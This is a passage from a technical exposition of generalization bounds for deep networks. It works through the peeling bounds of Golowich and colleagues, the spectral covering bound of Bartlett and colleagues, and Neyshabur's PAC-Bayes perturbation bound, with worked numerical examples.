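The proof repeats the step above. Since G is increasing, the best matrix still has a single nonzero row. Since G is nonnegative, G(|z|) ≤ G(z) + G(−z), and the two terms contribute equally because the random signs are symmetric, which gives a factor of 2. A version of the contraction lemma from Ledoux and Talagrand's book on probability in Banach spaces, valid for convex increasing functions of the sum, then removes σ. Unlike in ordinary peeling, the factor of 2 ends up outside G, while the norm limit M ends up inside.

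With an exponential for G, repeated peeling gives

n Rad_S(F) ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λ P ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖) ).

(There are only L−1 factors of 2, but the paper rounds up.) The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the right-hand side is at most

L ln 2/λ + λP²B²n/2 + PB√n.

The first term is what remains of the 2^L. The third bounds the mean of P‖Σ ε_i x_i‖. The second accounts for fluctuations around that mean: flipping one sign changes the quantity by at most 2PB, which is enough to make its tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance P²B²n. A larger λ shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the best compromise is λ = √(2 ln 2 · L)/(PB√n). Dividing by n gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

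Rad_S(F) ≤ B(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L / √n.

These are the factors that multiply BP/√n in the two bounds:

| Layers | Ordinary peeling, 2^(L−1) | Theorem 1, √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 |

The inverse of a function G that grows faster than the exponential would shrink the 2^L factor further. Golowich and colleagues considered using such a G, but the proof also requires a bound on the mean of G(‖Σ ε_i x_i‖), which is difficult to obtain when G grows that fast.

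### Ten layers in numbers

Suppose L = 10, B = 1 and every Frobenius norm equals 2. The product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the numerator in Theorem 1 is 4.72 × 1,024, or about 4,800. The bound falls to 0.1 when √n is about 48,000, which requires about 2.3 billion examples. Ordinary peeling would require about 27 trillion.

If every Frobenius norm were 1, about 2,200 examples would be enough. The squared product of the norms multiplies that number by a million, so improving the √L factor further would make little difference here.

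A Frobenius norm of 2 is small. A matrix with four singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0 has a Frobenius norm of 2 and a spectral norm of 1, whatever its width. Ledent and colleagues show more generally that when each layer has rank r and r singular values equal to 1, the bound corresponds to a sample size of order r^L. For r = 4 and ten layers, r^L is 1,048,576. No output of such a network has norm above B = 1, so no binary example can have a margin above 1. A complexity of 0.1 then adds at least 0.2 to the bound on the error rate, even with those 2.3 billion examples.

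### The version for row-wise 1-norms

Golowich and colleagues also apply the exponential device to a different norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. This limits the total weight into each unit separately, where the Frobenius norm limits the whole layer. If the row sums in layer i are at most M_i and the inputs have d coordinates, their Theorem 2 gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ 2B √(L + 1 + ln d) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L / √n.

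The proof measures the vector Σ ε_i σ(A g(x_i)) by its largest coordinate instead of its Euclidean length. The largest coordinate depends on only one row of A, so the proof can reduce to a single row immediately, without using homogeneity. At the input layer, the proof bounds the largest of d random sums, which produces the ln d. For ten layers and CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the factor in front of the norms is 8.7. The proof drops a factor of ½ in an exponent, and keeping it would replace the leading 2 by √2.

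A more precise form of the theorem depends only on how large each input coordinate is across the sample, so B can be the largest absolute coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, that is at most 1, whereas the Euclidean length can reach √3,072, or about 55. Which theorem gives the smaller bound also depends on the weights. A 1000 × 1000 identity matrix has row sums of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 31.6. If a matrix instead has a single nonzero row, made of 1,000 weights of equal size and with Euclidean length 1, that row's sum is 31.6 and the Frobenius norm is 1.

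Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, use the same device with a path norm, which sums the product of the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output. Their peeling ends with a finite set of 2d functions, the input coordinates with either sign. They then follow the proof of Massart's lemma with 2^L · 2d in place of 2d. If the path norm is at most V and the coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most V√(2 ln(2^L · 2d)/n). The factor 2^L comes from peeling the L layers, and it enters the bound through the logarithm.

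### What the proofs use

Neither theorem assumes anything about how the inputs arose. Both hold for any n inputs of bounded size, and independence enters only when one converts the complexity into a risk bound. The assumptions about the network are stricter:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Frobenius | Row-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar output | Removing the last matrix | yes | yes |
| σ acts on each coordinate separately | Reducing a matrix to one row | yes | yes |
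| σ is 1-Lipschitz and σ(0) = 0 | Removing σ by contraction | yes | yes |
| σ is positively homogeneous | Moving row lengths outside σ | yes | no |
| No bias terms | Every layer has the form σ(A g(x)) | yes | yes |
| Norms measured from zero | Reducing a matrix to one row | yes | yes |

The Frobenius version of the proof relies on homogeneity. Suppose the activation is a ReLU clipped at 1, the Frobenius-norm bound is M = 10, and there is a single input with g(x) = 1. A matrix with one row of length 10 produces an output of length 1, while a matrix with a hundred rows of length 1 produces an output of length 10. The best matrix now has more than one nonzero row, so the proof breaks down. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) proves a width-free bound for any element-wise Lipschitz activation under Frobenius-norm constraints,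 but the bound depends strongly on depth.

The row-wise version is the safer choice for other activations. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) applies it to arbitrary 1-Lipschitz activations. GELU narrowly fails this condition because its slope reaches about 1.13. Absorbing that constant into the norms multiplies the bound by 3 over the nine nonlinearities of a ten-layer network, and by nearly 400 over 49 nonlinearities. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) adapts the exponential peeling to GELU and similar activations under row-wise limits, with an explicit depth factor of about √L or L.

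Neyshabur and colleagues mention that biases can be included in a ReLU network by adding a unit whose value is always 1 and treating each bias as a weight from that unit. Every layer must then pass the 1 on to the next, which takes an extra row containing a single weight of 1. In the Frobenius version, this row raises a norm of 2 to √5 even if all the biases are zero. In the ten-layer example, nine layers pass the constant on and the input length rises from 1 to √2, so the bound grows by a factor of 3.9 and the required sample by a factor of 15. In the row-wise version, the extra row has a sum of 1 and does not raise the maximum as long as M_i is at least 1. Each bias counts towards the sum of its own row.

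The assumption of a scalar output is harder to relax. Golowich and colleagues remark that the argument "easily carries over" to networks with vector outputs followed by a real-valued Lipschitz loss. They suggest peeling off the loss with a variant of Lemma 1, but omit the details. Magen and Shamir later proved that the argument cannot carry over to every Lipschitz loss. They study a single matrix with ‖A‖_F ≤ M, followed by a Lipschitz function of the whole output vector. For some such functions, the number of examples needed to bring the gap below t is exponential in M²/t², whereas a scalar linear predictor needs only about M²/t². Their construction uses a number of outputs that is also exponential in M²/t², so it does not rule out a good bound for ten classes. But anyone applying Theorem 1 to a multi-class network should either prove the variant of Lemma 1 for the loss in question or accept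 a bound that grows with the number of classes.

The same theorem shows why the activation has to act on each coordinate separately. Max-pooling, for example, is Lipschitz but combines several coordinates, so Lemma 1 does not cover it. No proof could recover the same rate for Lipschitz functions of this kind in general.

Random initial matrices already have large Frobenius norms, which is a reason to measure the norms from the initial weights instead of from zero. The reduction to one row then fails, however, because matrices close to the initial one generally have many nonzero rows. Magen and Shamir prove that, for a single matrix followed by a general Lipschitz function, limiting the Frobenius distance from a nonzero reference matrix gives no size-independent guarantee, even if the reference matrix has a very small spectral norm. They do obtain such a guarantee for networks with one hidden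 layer and a smooth element-wise activation.

### Removing the depth factor

Some very deep networks are no more complex than linear predictors. Suppose every layer after the first has one unit with a single weight. A chain of ReLUs with positive weights only rescales its input, so the network is equivalent to one ReLU unit, with complexity of order PB/√n at any depth. The bound in Theorem 1 still includes a factor of √L for this network. Golowich and colleagues found a bound without that factor by observing that a deep network with a bounded product of norms must have a layer that is almost this thin.

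A linear network of diagonal matrices, each with a diagonal of Euclidean norm at most 1, illustrates why. The network multiplies the diagonals coordinate by coordinate, and this product shrinks towards zero exponentially fast with depth unless nearly all the diagonals concentrate on the same coordinate. A deep network of this kind that computes anything non-trivial therefore consists mostly of matrices close to rank one.

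The general argument compares two norms. For any finite p ≥ 1, the ratio of a matrix's Schatten p-norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one. Suppose that the product of the Schatten norms is at most M and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. Then the L ratios multiply to at most M/Γ, so among the first r layers at least one ratio is no larger than (M/Γ)^(1/r), which is close to 1 when r is large. Replacing that layer's matrix by its leading singular component changes the output, by their Theorem 3, by at most

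B ‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖ · (2p ln(M/Γ)/r)^(1/p).

For Frobenius norms (p = 2), with M/Γ = 10 and r = 100, at least one ratio is at most 1.023, and the output changes by at most 30% of its largest possible length. The bound on the output change decreases slowly as r grows, reaching 3% only at r = 10,000.

The output of a rank-one matrix is a fixed vector scaled by a single number. Everything above that layer is therefore a function of one real variable, with Lipschitz constant at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers above. The modified network is thus a shallow network of at most r layers followed by a one-dimensional Lipschitz function.

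Such functions add little complexity, even if one allows all of them. To describe a 1-Lipschitz function on the interval from −R to R with precision η, it suffices to record at about 2R/η grid points whether it goes up, goes down or stays level, so about 3^(2R/η) functions approximate the whole class. Golowich and colleagues use this count in Theorem 4. If a class H has values between −R and R, then composing it with all K-Lipschitz functions that share the same value at zero gives a complexity of at most

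cK(R/√n + (ln n)^(3/2) · Rad_S(H)),

for a universal constant c. Their Theorem 5 combines the two results, with a small additional term because the position of the nearly rank-one layer can differ from network to network.

The remaining choice is r. Ignoring logarithms, the shallow network contributes about √(r/n) by Theorem 1, and the rank-one replacement contributes about 1/√r. The two are equal when r is about √n, and both are then about n^(−1/4). With the logarithms restored, and for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, Corollary 1 bounds the complexity of the loss class by a constant times

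(BP/γ) · min{ (ln n)^(3/4) √(ln(P/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) },

where P is again the product of the Frobenius limits and logarithms below 1 count as 1. The first term in the minimum does not depend on depth or width, but to halve it one needs about 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for the second.

The first term is too large to help for networks of ordinary depth. With n = 50,000, ln(P/Γ) set to 1 and constants ignored, the first term is about 0.40, while √(L/n) is 0.014 for ten layers. The first term is smaller only beyond about 8,000 layers. The corollary is best read as a proof that norm limits alone can make the required sample size independent of network size.

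It also requires P to stay bounded as the network gets deeper, an assumption that Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, P is at least 2^L and the exponential dependence on depth returns. Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that some dependence on a product of norms is generally unavoidable when a bound uses only the layers' norms. Low-rank weights do not solve the problem. Ledent and colleagues point to evidence that training pushes deep networks towards low rank, but the limiting rank is the smallest that can represent the training data, which need not be one. At rank four with equal singular values, P/Γ still doubles with every layer.

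Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, found a way to remove √L in many cases without the slower rate. Theorem 1 peels all the layers in one go and controls the fluctuations only at the input. Sellke peels a few layers at a time and controls the fluctuations at each stage by means of spectral norms, which are smaller. Let R_j be the product of ‖A_i‖/‖A_i‖_F over the first j layers, with R_0 = 1 (using the limits on these norms). His bound is

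Rad_S(F) ≤ 15BP √(R_0 + R_1 + ⋯ + R_{L−1}) / √n.

If each ratio is ½, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. It grows in proportion to L only if nearly all the early layers are close to rank one.

In the ten-layer example with spectral norms of 1, however, the factor in front of BP/√n is 21, compared with 4.7 in Theorem 1. Most of this excess comes from a loose constant in Sellke's estimate of the fluctuations, which is 5 where Golowich and colleagues' proof has ½. If ½ replaces the 5, peeling two layers at a time gives a factor of about 3.2. The number of examples needed for a complexity of 0.1 then falls only to about 1.1 billion, from 2.3 billion under Theorem 1, because the product of the Frobenius norms is still 1,024.

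## Covering whole layers: the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Peeling reduces every weight matrix to a single row, which brings the product of Frobenius norms into its bounds. Bartlett and colleagues keep the matrices whole. They approximate the infinitely many networks in the class on the training inputs with a finite list, then count the list. In the resulting bound, only the spectral norms multiply across layers, and the larger norms enter through a sum. For ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁵, while the corresponding factor in the spectral bound is about 32,000.

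### The theorem

Let σ_i be ρ_i-Lipschitz with σ_i(0) = 0, and let M_1, …, M_L be reference matrices chosen before seeing the data. The spectral complexity of a network with weights A_1, …, A_L is

R_A = (∏ ρ_i ‖A_i‖) · ( Σ (‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖A_i‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Write X for the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs. Theorem 1.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

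error ≤ R̂_γ(F) + Õ( ‖X‖_F R_A ln h / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, including a factor of ln n. The bound is post hoc because of the grid over norms and margins described earlier.

The data enter through ‖X‖_F/n, which is the root mean square length of the inputs divided by √n, and so is at most B/√n. The first bracket of R_A is the familiar bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Dividing R_A by γ cancels the scale of the last matrix, A_L, exactly only if its reference matrix M_L is zero, because the distance from A_L to a nonzero reference does not change in proportion to A_L.

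The second bracket is the correction factor. With zero as the reference, it depends on the ratio of each matrix's (2,1) norm to its spectral norm, which lies between 1 and h. The factor ln h comes from counting the entries of a weight matrix. The proof gives √ln(2h²), which is 3.8 for h = 1,000, but the version of the bound with explicit constants has ln(2h), which is 7.6.

The first preprint used the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A_i − M_i instead of the (2,1) norm. That bound is still valid, but the published one can be smaller by a factor of up to √h.

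### Stage one: covering one layer

A cover of a function class at radius η is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies within η of one of them. The covering number N(η) is the size of the smallest such set. The distance between two functions F and G is here the square root of Σ ‖F(x_i) − G(x_i)‖², summed over the n training inputs, so two networks with very different weights are close if they produce similar outputs on those inputs.

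The cover for a single layer uses Maurey's sparsification lemma. Suppose a vector U is a weighted average of N vectors, each of length at most c. Draw k of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average the draws. The result has expectation U, and its expected squared distance from U is at most c²/k. Some draw must do at least this well, so some list of k vectors, possibly with repeats, has a plain average within c/√k of U. There are at most N^k such lists, so taking k = ⌈c²/η²⌉ gives a cover of all the weighted averages at scale η, whose size N(η) satisfies ln N(η) ≤ k ln N. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the vectors and grows only logarithmically with N.

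Tong Zhang used the lemma in 2002 to cover linear predictors, and *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) uses it for transformers. Bartlett and colleagues apply it to a whole matrix. A layer with weights A turns the inputs X into XAᵀ. This product is a sum with one term per entry of A: the entry in row j and column l multiplies a matrix whose j-th column is the l-th column of X and whose other columns are zero. Let b be the limit on ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁, and rescale all these building blocks to Frobenius norm b‖X‖_F. The weights on the blocks must then add up to at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row of A separately, shows that they do, because the lengths of the rows add up to at most b. (A block and its negative, in equal amounts, make up any shortfall.) With both signs there are at most 2h² blocks, so Maurey's lemma gives

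ln N(η) ≤ ⌈b²‖X‖_F²/η²⌉ ln(2h²).

This is the case of Lemma 3.2 of Bartlett and colleagues that the theorem needs. Each element of the cover is XÂᵀ for a matrix Â with at most k nonzero entries. For a 1000 × 1000 layer with (2,1) norm 10, inputs of length 1 and an allowed root mean square error of 0.1 per example, k is 10,000. Each Â then has at most 1% of its million entries nonzero, and ln N(η) is at most about 145,000.

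The general form of the lemma allows other norms. A limit a on the Frobenius norm gives the same expression with a²m in place of b², where m is the number of units in the layer. The complexity then grows by a factor of √m, which is why the theorem uses the (2,1) norm.

Sparse approximation gives a large bound when the required error is small. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, count the same averages in a second way and find that ln N(η) is also at most 2W ln(1 + k) for a layer with W weights. In the example above, an error of 0.001 requires k = 10⁸. Lemma 3.2 then bounds ln N(η) by 1.45 billion, while the second count bounds it by 37 million. The drawback of the second count is that it brings the number of parameters back into the bound.

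### Stage two: pushing the cover through the network

The cover of the whole network is built layer by layer. Stage one supplies a finite list of approximations to XA_1ᵀ, and applying σ_1 to each gives a list of approximate outputs of the first layer. Each of these outputs is then the input for a new list at the second layer, and so on. The list sizes multiply from layer to layer, so their logarithms add.

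Let X_i be the true outputs of layer i on the sample and X̂_i the approximate ones. If ‖A_i‖ ≤ s_i and the new approximation at layer i has an error of at most η_i, then the triangle inequality gives

‖X_i − X̂_i‖_F ≤ ρ_i s_i ‖X_{i−1} − X̂_{i−1}‖_F + ρ_i η_i.

The first term is the error from earlier layers after it passes through layer i. An error of η_i at layer i therefore reaches the output multiplied by at most ρ_i times the product of ρ_j s_j over the later layers. The covering number of layer i also depends on the size of its input, which is at most ‖X‖_F times the product of ρ_j s_j over the earlier layers, because every σ_j maps zero to zero. Together, these two products include the spectral norm of every layer except layer i.

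This construction covers the layers' outputs on the sample. Older proofs covered the weight matrices directly, which made the number of parameters a factor in the bound.

It remains to choose the errors η_i. Let K be the product of ρ_i s_i over all layers, let b_i be the limit on ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖₂,₁, and write r_i = b_i/s_i. Suppose layer i may cause a share α_i of the total output error η, with the shares adding up to 1. Substituting the corresponding η_i into Lemma 3.2 and adding up the layers gives

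ln N(η) ≤ (K²‖X‖_F² ln(2h²)/η²) · Σ r_i²/α_i².

At the minimum, moving a little of the error budget from one layer to another must not change the sum. This requires r_i²/α_i³ to be the same for every layer, so α_i is proportional to r_i^(2/3). Inserting these shares turns the sum into (Σ r_i^(2/3))³, and the result is Theorem 3.3:

ln N(η) ≤ (K²‖X‖_F² ln(2h²)/η²) · ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )³.

The complexity depends on the square root of this expression, which explains the exponent 3/2 in R_A. For two layers with ratios 1 and 8, the best shares are 1/5 and 4/5, and the correction factor is 5^(3/2), or 11.2. Equal shares would give 16.1. In general, they give L√(Σ r_i²), which is never smaller than the optimum.

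Graf and colleagues found a gap in the proof of Theorem 3.3. The sparse matrices from stage one may violate the spectral limits, which the bound on the next layer's input relies on. Replacing each sparse matrix with a nearby one that satisfies the limits doubles the radius. A better parameter choice in stage three offsets this by a factor of 3/2, so the leading constant of the risk bound for norms fixed in advance rises from 72 to 96.

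The original proof also omits the rounding up in Lemma 3.2. In the corrected version by Graf and colleagues, rounding makes each layer contribute at least 1 to the sum, even if its weights are very close to the reference matrix. This seems avoidable, because a single matrix covers the layer if the number to be rounded is at most 1, and otherwise rounding at most doubles it, so an extra factor of √2 in the complexity is enough. None of these repairs changes how the bound depends on n or on the norms.

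### Stage three: from covers to Rademacher complexity

The risk bound needs a cover of the losses. The margin is 2-Lipschitz in the vector of scores and the ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so a cover of the outputs at radius γη/2 gives a cover of the losses at radius η. For the losses, then,

ln N(η) ≤ Q²/η², with Q = (2K‖X‖_F/γ) √ln(2h²) · ( Σ r_i^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The simplest way to use this is to pick one radius η, replace each function by the nearest element of the cover, and apply Massart's lemma to the finite list. This bounds the Rademacher complexity by η/√n + √2 Q/(η√n), which is about 2.4√(Q/n) at the best η. Since Q contains ‖X‖_F, which grows like √n, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

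Dudley's entropy integral improves the rate by using many radii: √n, √n/2, √n/4 and so on. Each function is written as a sum of steps from one approximation to the next finer one. Around radius η the steps have length at most 3η, and there are at most N(η)² of them. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution to E sup Σ ε_i f(x_i) by 6η√ln N(η), which equals 6Q at every radius. The total is therefore of order Q times the number of radii, which is of order ln n. Dividing by n gives a complexity of order Q ln n/n, which shrinks as ln n/√n. Inserting this into the margin bound completes the proof of Theorem 1.1.

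Dudley's integral gives a better rate but has larger constants. With the constants in the paper's version, it improves on the single-radius estimate only when the bound on the complexity is already below roughly 0.07.

It is unclear whether proving this bound requires covers. In his *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky calls it "a little eerie" that nobody seems to know how to prove exactly this bound by peeling.

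### The number of classes

Covers treat a network's output as one vector, so stage three contributes the same amount to the bound for a thousand classes as for two. Bartlett and colleagues report that bounds in earlier work, which treated each score separately, included a factor equal to the square root of the number of classes.

The bound still depends implicitly on the number of classes, because the last matrix has one row per class and its (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of the rows. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, point out that if all rows have about the same length, this norm grows linearly with the number of classes. If the Frobenius norm of the last matrix stays constant instead, the (2,1) norm grows with the square root of that number. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes multiplies it by 100 in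 the first case and by 10 in the second.

Their own bound uses the fact that a margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any single score. This lets them replace the (2,1) norm of the last matrix with its Frobenius norm, and its spectral norm with the length of its longest row. If the Frobenius norm is constant, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of classes, but it gains an extra factor of L. They argue that this logarithmic dependence cannot be improved without worsening the dependence on n, since the bound would otherwise give good guarantees for classifiers trained on fewer examples than classes.

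### Choosing the reference matrices

The reference matrices enter in stage one. Since XAᵀ = XMᵀ + X(A − M)ᵀ, one can cover the products with A − M and add XMᵀ to every element of the cover. This doesn't change the number of elements, so A affects the size of the cover only through its distance from M. However, M must be independent of the training sample. Random initial weights satisfy this condition, but weights from an earlier training run on the same examples do not.

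Zero is the simplest choice of reference matrix, and Bartlett and colleagues consider it sufficient for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The initial weights are a better choice when training changes the matrices only a little. A 1000 × 1000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/1000 has a spectral norm of about 2. Each of its rows has length about 1, so its (2,1) norm is about 1,000. Suppose that training adds a change of (2,1) norm 20 to each of ten such layers and barely affects their spectral norms. Using zero as the reference gives a ratio of about 500 for each layer and a correction factor of about 15,800. Using the initial weights reduces the ratio to 10 and the factor to 316. The product of the spectral norms is 1,024 in both cases, because it does not depend on the reference matrices.

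With the initial weights as reference, R_A is zero if the weights do not move. Graf and colleagues consider this shift of the cover more natural than applying the triangle inequality to the norms, which would bring the norms of the initial weights into the bound. Magen and Shamir's negative result for nonzero reference matrices does not conflict with Theorem 1.1, because it concerns size-independent guarantees based on Frobenius distances. Theorem 1.1 uses the (2,1) distance, which can be √h times larger, and also contains ln h.

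The identity is a good reference matrix for layers that change their input only slightly. Such a layer has a (2,1) norm close to h but is close to the identity, so its measured complexity is much lower with the identity as the reference than with zero. Bartlett and colleagues suggest this choice for ResNets, whose skip connections need separate treatment. If the choice is unclear in advance, one can evaluate the bound for all three references, each with failure probability δ/3, and keep the smallest result.

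### How the bound depends on depth

With zero as the reference, the correction factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound grows with the number of layers L, although they describe the bound as free of L outside logarithms. L appears in the notation only as the limit of a sum and a product, but the sum has L terms, each at least 1. The correction factor therefore lies between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)h. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the bound is never below B ∏‖A_i‖ √(L³/n), up to logarithms. Even if the product of the norms stays constant, the bound becomes trivial once L is of order n^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for n = 50,000.

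The explicit constants make matters much worse. A network whose outputs have length at most K‖x‖ cannot reach a margin above √2 K‖x‖. If all training examples have margin at least γ, then K‖X‖_F/(γ√n) is at least 1/√2, and with the original constant of 72 the complexity term is at least

51 · ln(2h) · ln n · L^(3/2)/√n.

For ten layers of width 1,000, this drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 96 billion, even with the most favourable weights. Applying the single-radius estimate to Theorem 3.3 as stated lowers the threshold to about 15 million. Most of the 96 billion therefore comes from loose constants and logarithms, but both estimates contain the factor L^(3/2).

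Golowich and colleagues also apply their rank-one replacement to this bound and obtain a version without L. This version requires the ratios of (2,1) to spectral norm and the product of the Schatten p-norms to stay bounded. Its rate is n^(−1/(2+3p)) up to logarithms. For p = 1 that is n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples.

It is less clear how much of the dependence on depth is real. The paper's lower bound contains the product of the spectral norms but not the correction factor. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* attribute some of the looseness to the induction, which treats the layers separately and so cannot account for how they work together.

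### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Lipschitz nonlinearities | Carrying errors to the next layer | A trainable nonlinearity needs its own cover |
| σ_i(0) = 0 | Bounding the size of each layer's input | That bound gains an extra term at each layer |
| Reference matrices chosen in advance | Fixing the class and shifting its cover | The class depends on the sample, so the risk bound fails |
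| Independent data from one distribution | Passing from complexity to risk | Theorem 3.3 still holds, but Theorem 1.1 does not follow |
| No sharing of weights | Counting the choices for each layer separately | The bound holds but counts a shared weight at every use |

Tanh and GELU meet the condition σ_i(0) = 0, but the standard sigmoid doesn't, because it maps 0 to 1/2. A layer of 1,000 sigmoids maps the zero vector to a vector of length 15.8, and the bound on the next layer's input has to include that length.

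The theorem still holds for networks with shared weights, because they form a subset of the class it covers, but the bound is looser than necessary for them. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions of an image. Its full matrix repeats the filter once per position, and the (2,1) norm adds up all the copies.

The spectral bound handles biases as the Frobenius bound does, through an extra input that always equals 1. The row that passes this 1 to the next layer adds nothing to the correction factor if the reference matrix also contains it. But the enlarged matrix has a spectral norm of at least 1, which can increase the bound if the original norms were smaller.

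This bound does not require several conditions used in the peeling proofs. The nonlinearities need not be positively homogeneous or act on each coordinate separately, so max-pooling is allowed, with its Lipschitz constant as ρ_i. The output can be a vector. Assuming homogeneity would slightly improve the union bound, since one could first balance the spectral norms across layers, but Bartlett and colleagues did not do this because the rebalanced matrices are harder to compare with nonzero reference matrices.

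The induction over layers is more general than Theorem 1.1. Its abstract form, Lemma A.7 of the paper, works with any choice of norms. For each layer, it requires a limit on how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and a covering number for the layer's outputs on a given set of inputs. The spectral and (2,1) norms are one way to bound these quantities. Extending the result to a new kind of layer means finding both quantities for that layer, and the rest of the proof can stay the same.

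## Neyshabur's perturbation bound, and the three results on the same networks

The covering proof replaces each weight matrix with a sparse approximation and follows the error to the output. Neyshabur and colleagues also follow an error through the layers, but theirs comes from random noise added to the weights. If a network tolerates a lot of noise without changing its predictions, the bound is small. Their proof uses PAC-Bayes theory rather than Rademacher complexity or covering numbers. PAC-Bayes combines "probably approximately correct" learning with Bayesian statistics to bound the average error of a randomly drawn predictor.

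### From noisy networks to a single network

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two probability distributions over the weights. One chooses the prior P before seeing the data, while the posterior may depend on the data. Here the posterior is the distribution of w + u, where w is the vector of all trained weights and u is random noise. The divergence KL(w + u‖P) is the average, over draws from the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. It is zero when the distributions agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

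E_u R(w + u) ≤ E_u R̂(w + u) + 2√(2(KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where R and R̂ are the error rates on new data and on the training data.

This inequality concerns noisy networks, and the margin turns it into a statement about the trained network itself. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, for all allowed inputs at once. Then Lemma 1 of the paper states that

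error ≤ R̂_γ + 4√((KL(w + u‖P) + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where R̂_γ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ.

The proof keeps only the noise vectors that meet the condition, which change the difference between two scores by less than γ/2. So wherever the trained network makes a mistake, the noisy network has a margin below γ/2. If the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin below γ there. Applying the PAC-Bayes bound to the noisy network at margin γ/2 gives the result. Discarding up to half of the noise distribution raises the divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1), which accounts for the larger constant.

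### How far noise moves the output

Lemma 2 is the perturbation bound. Add a matrix U_i to each weight matrix A_i of a ReLU network, with ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖A_i‖/L. For any input of length at most B, the output then moves by at most

eB · ∏‖A_i‖ · Σ ‖U_i‖/‖A_i‖.

To prove this, let Δ_i be the change in the output of layer i. At the next layer, the perturbed matrix acts on the change so far, and U_{i+1} acts on the original output of layer i. Hence

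Δ_{i+1} ≤ (‖A_{i+1}‖ + ‖U_{i+1}‖) Δ_i + ‖U_{i+1}‖ · B‖A_1‖ ⋯ ‖A_i‖.

The condition on U_{i+1} keeps the bracket below (1 + 1/L)‖A_{i+1}‖, and the product of L factors of 1 + 1/L is less than e. As in the covering proof, an error at one layer reaches the output multiplied by the spectral norms of all the other layers. The argument requires of the ReLU only that it is 1-Lipschitz and maps zero to zero.

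For ten layers of spectral norm 1, B = 1 and perturbations of spectral norm 0.01, the lemma bounds the change in the network's output by 0.27. Solving the recursion exactly gives 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.105, so the factor e makes the bound loose for small perturbations.

### How much noise the margin allows

Let every entry of the noise be an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. With probability at least ½, all L noise matrices then have spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Suppose for now that every layer has the same spectral norm β. Lemma 2 keeps the output within γ/4 of its original value if

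σ = γ / (42 L B β^(L−1) √(h ln(4Lh))).

The constant 42 includes some slack for the next step. For L = 10, h = 1000 and B = γ = β = 1, σ is about 0.000023. A typical entry of an orthogonal matrix of this size is 0.032, so the allowed noise is less than 0.1% of a typical weight.

The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same σ. The divergence between two Gaussians that differ only in their centres is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². Here that is

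KL = Σ‖A_i‖_F² / (2σ²),

because the squared length of w is the sum of all squared weights. This is how the Frobenius norm enters the bound. The spectral norms, the factor L√h and the margin all enter through σ. For ten orthogonal layers, the divergence is about 9.3 × 10¹², and the last term of Lemma 1 falls below 1 only beyond 150 trillion examples.

The factor √h arises because the noise must be harmless for every input at once. In a single linear unit with h inputs, the noise typically moves the output by about σB on any given input of length B, but by about σB√h on the worst input of that length. The PAC-Bayes bound for this unit is therefore about √h times the bound MB/√n for linear predictors, even without its logarithmic factors.

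### Rebalancing the layers

One noise level suits all layers only if their spectral norms are equal. For ReLU networks, we can assume this without loss of generality. Multiplying each A_i by β/‖A_i‖, where β is the geometric mean of the spectral norms, gives every layer spectral norm β. These factors multiply to 1, so by positive homogeneity the network computes the same function. The product of the spectral norms and the ratios ‖A_i‖_F/‖A_i‖ also stay the same. A bound in terms of these quantities therefore holds for all ReLU networks if it holds for those with equal spectral norms.

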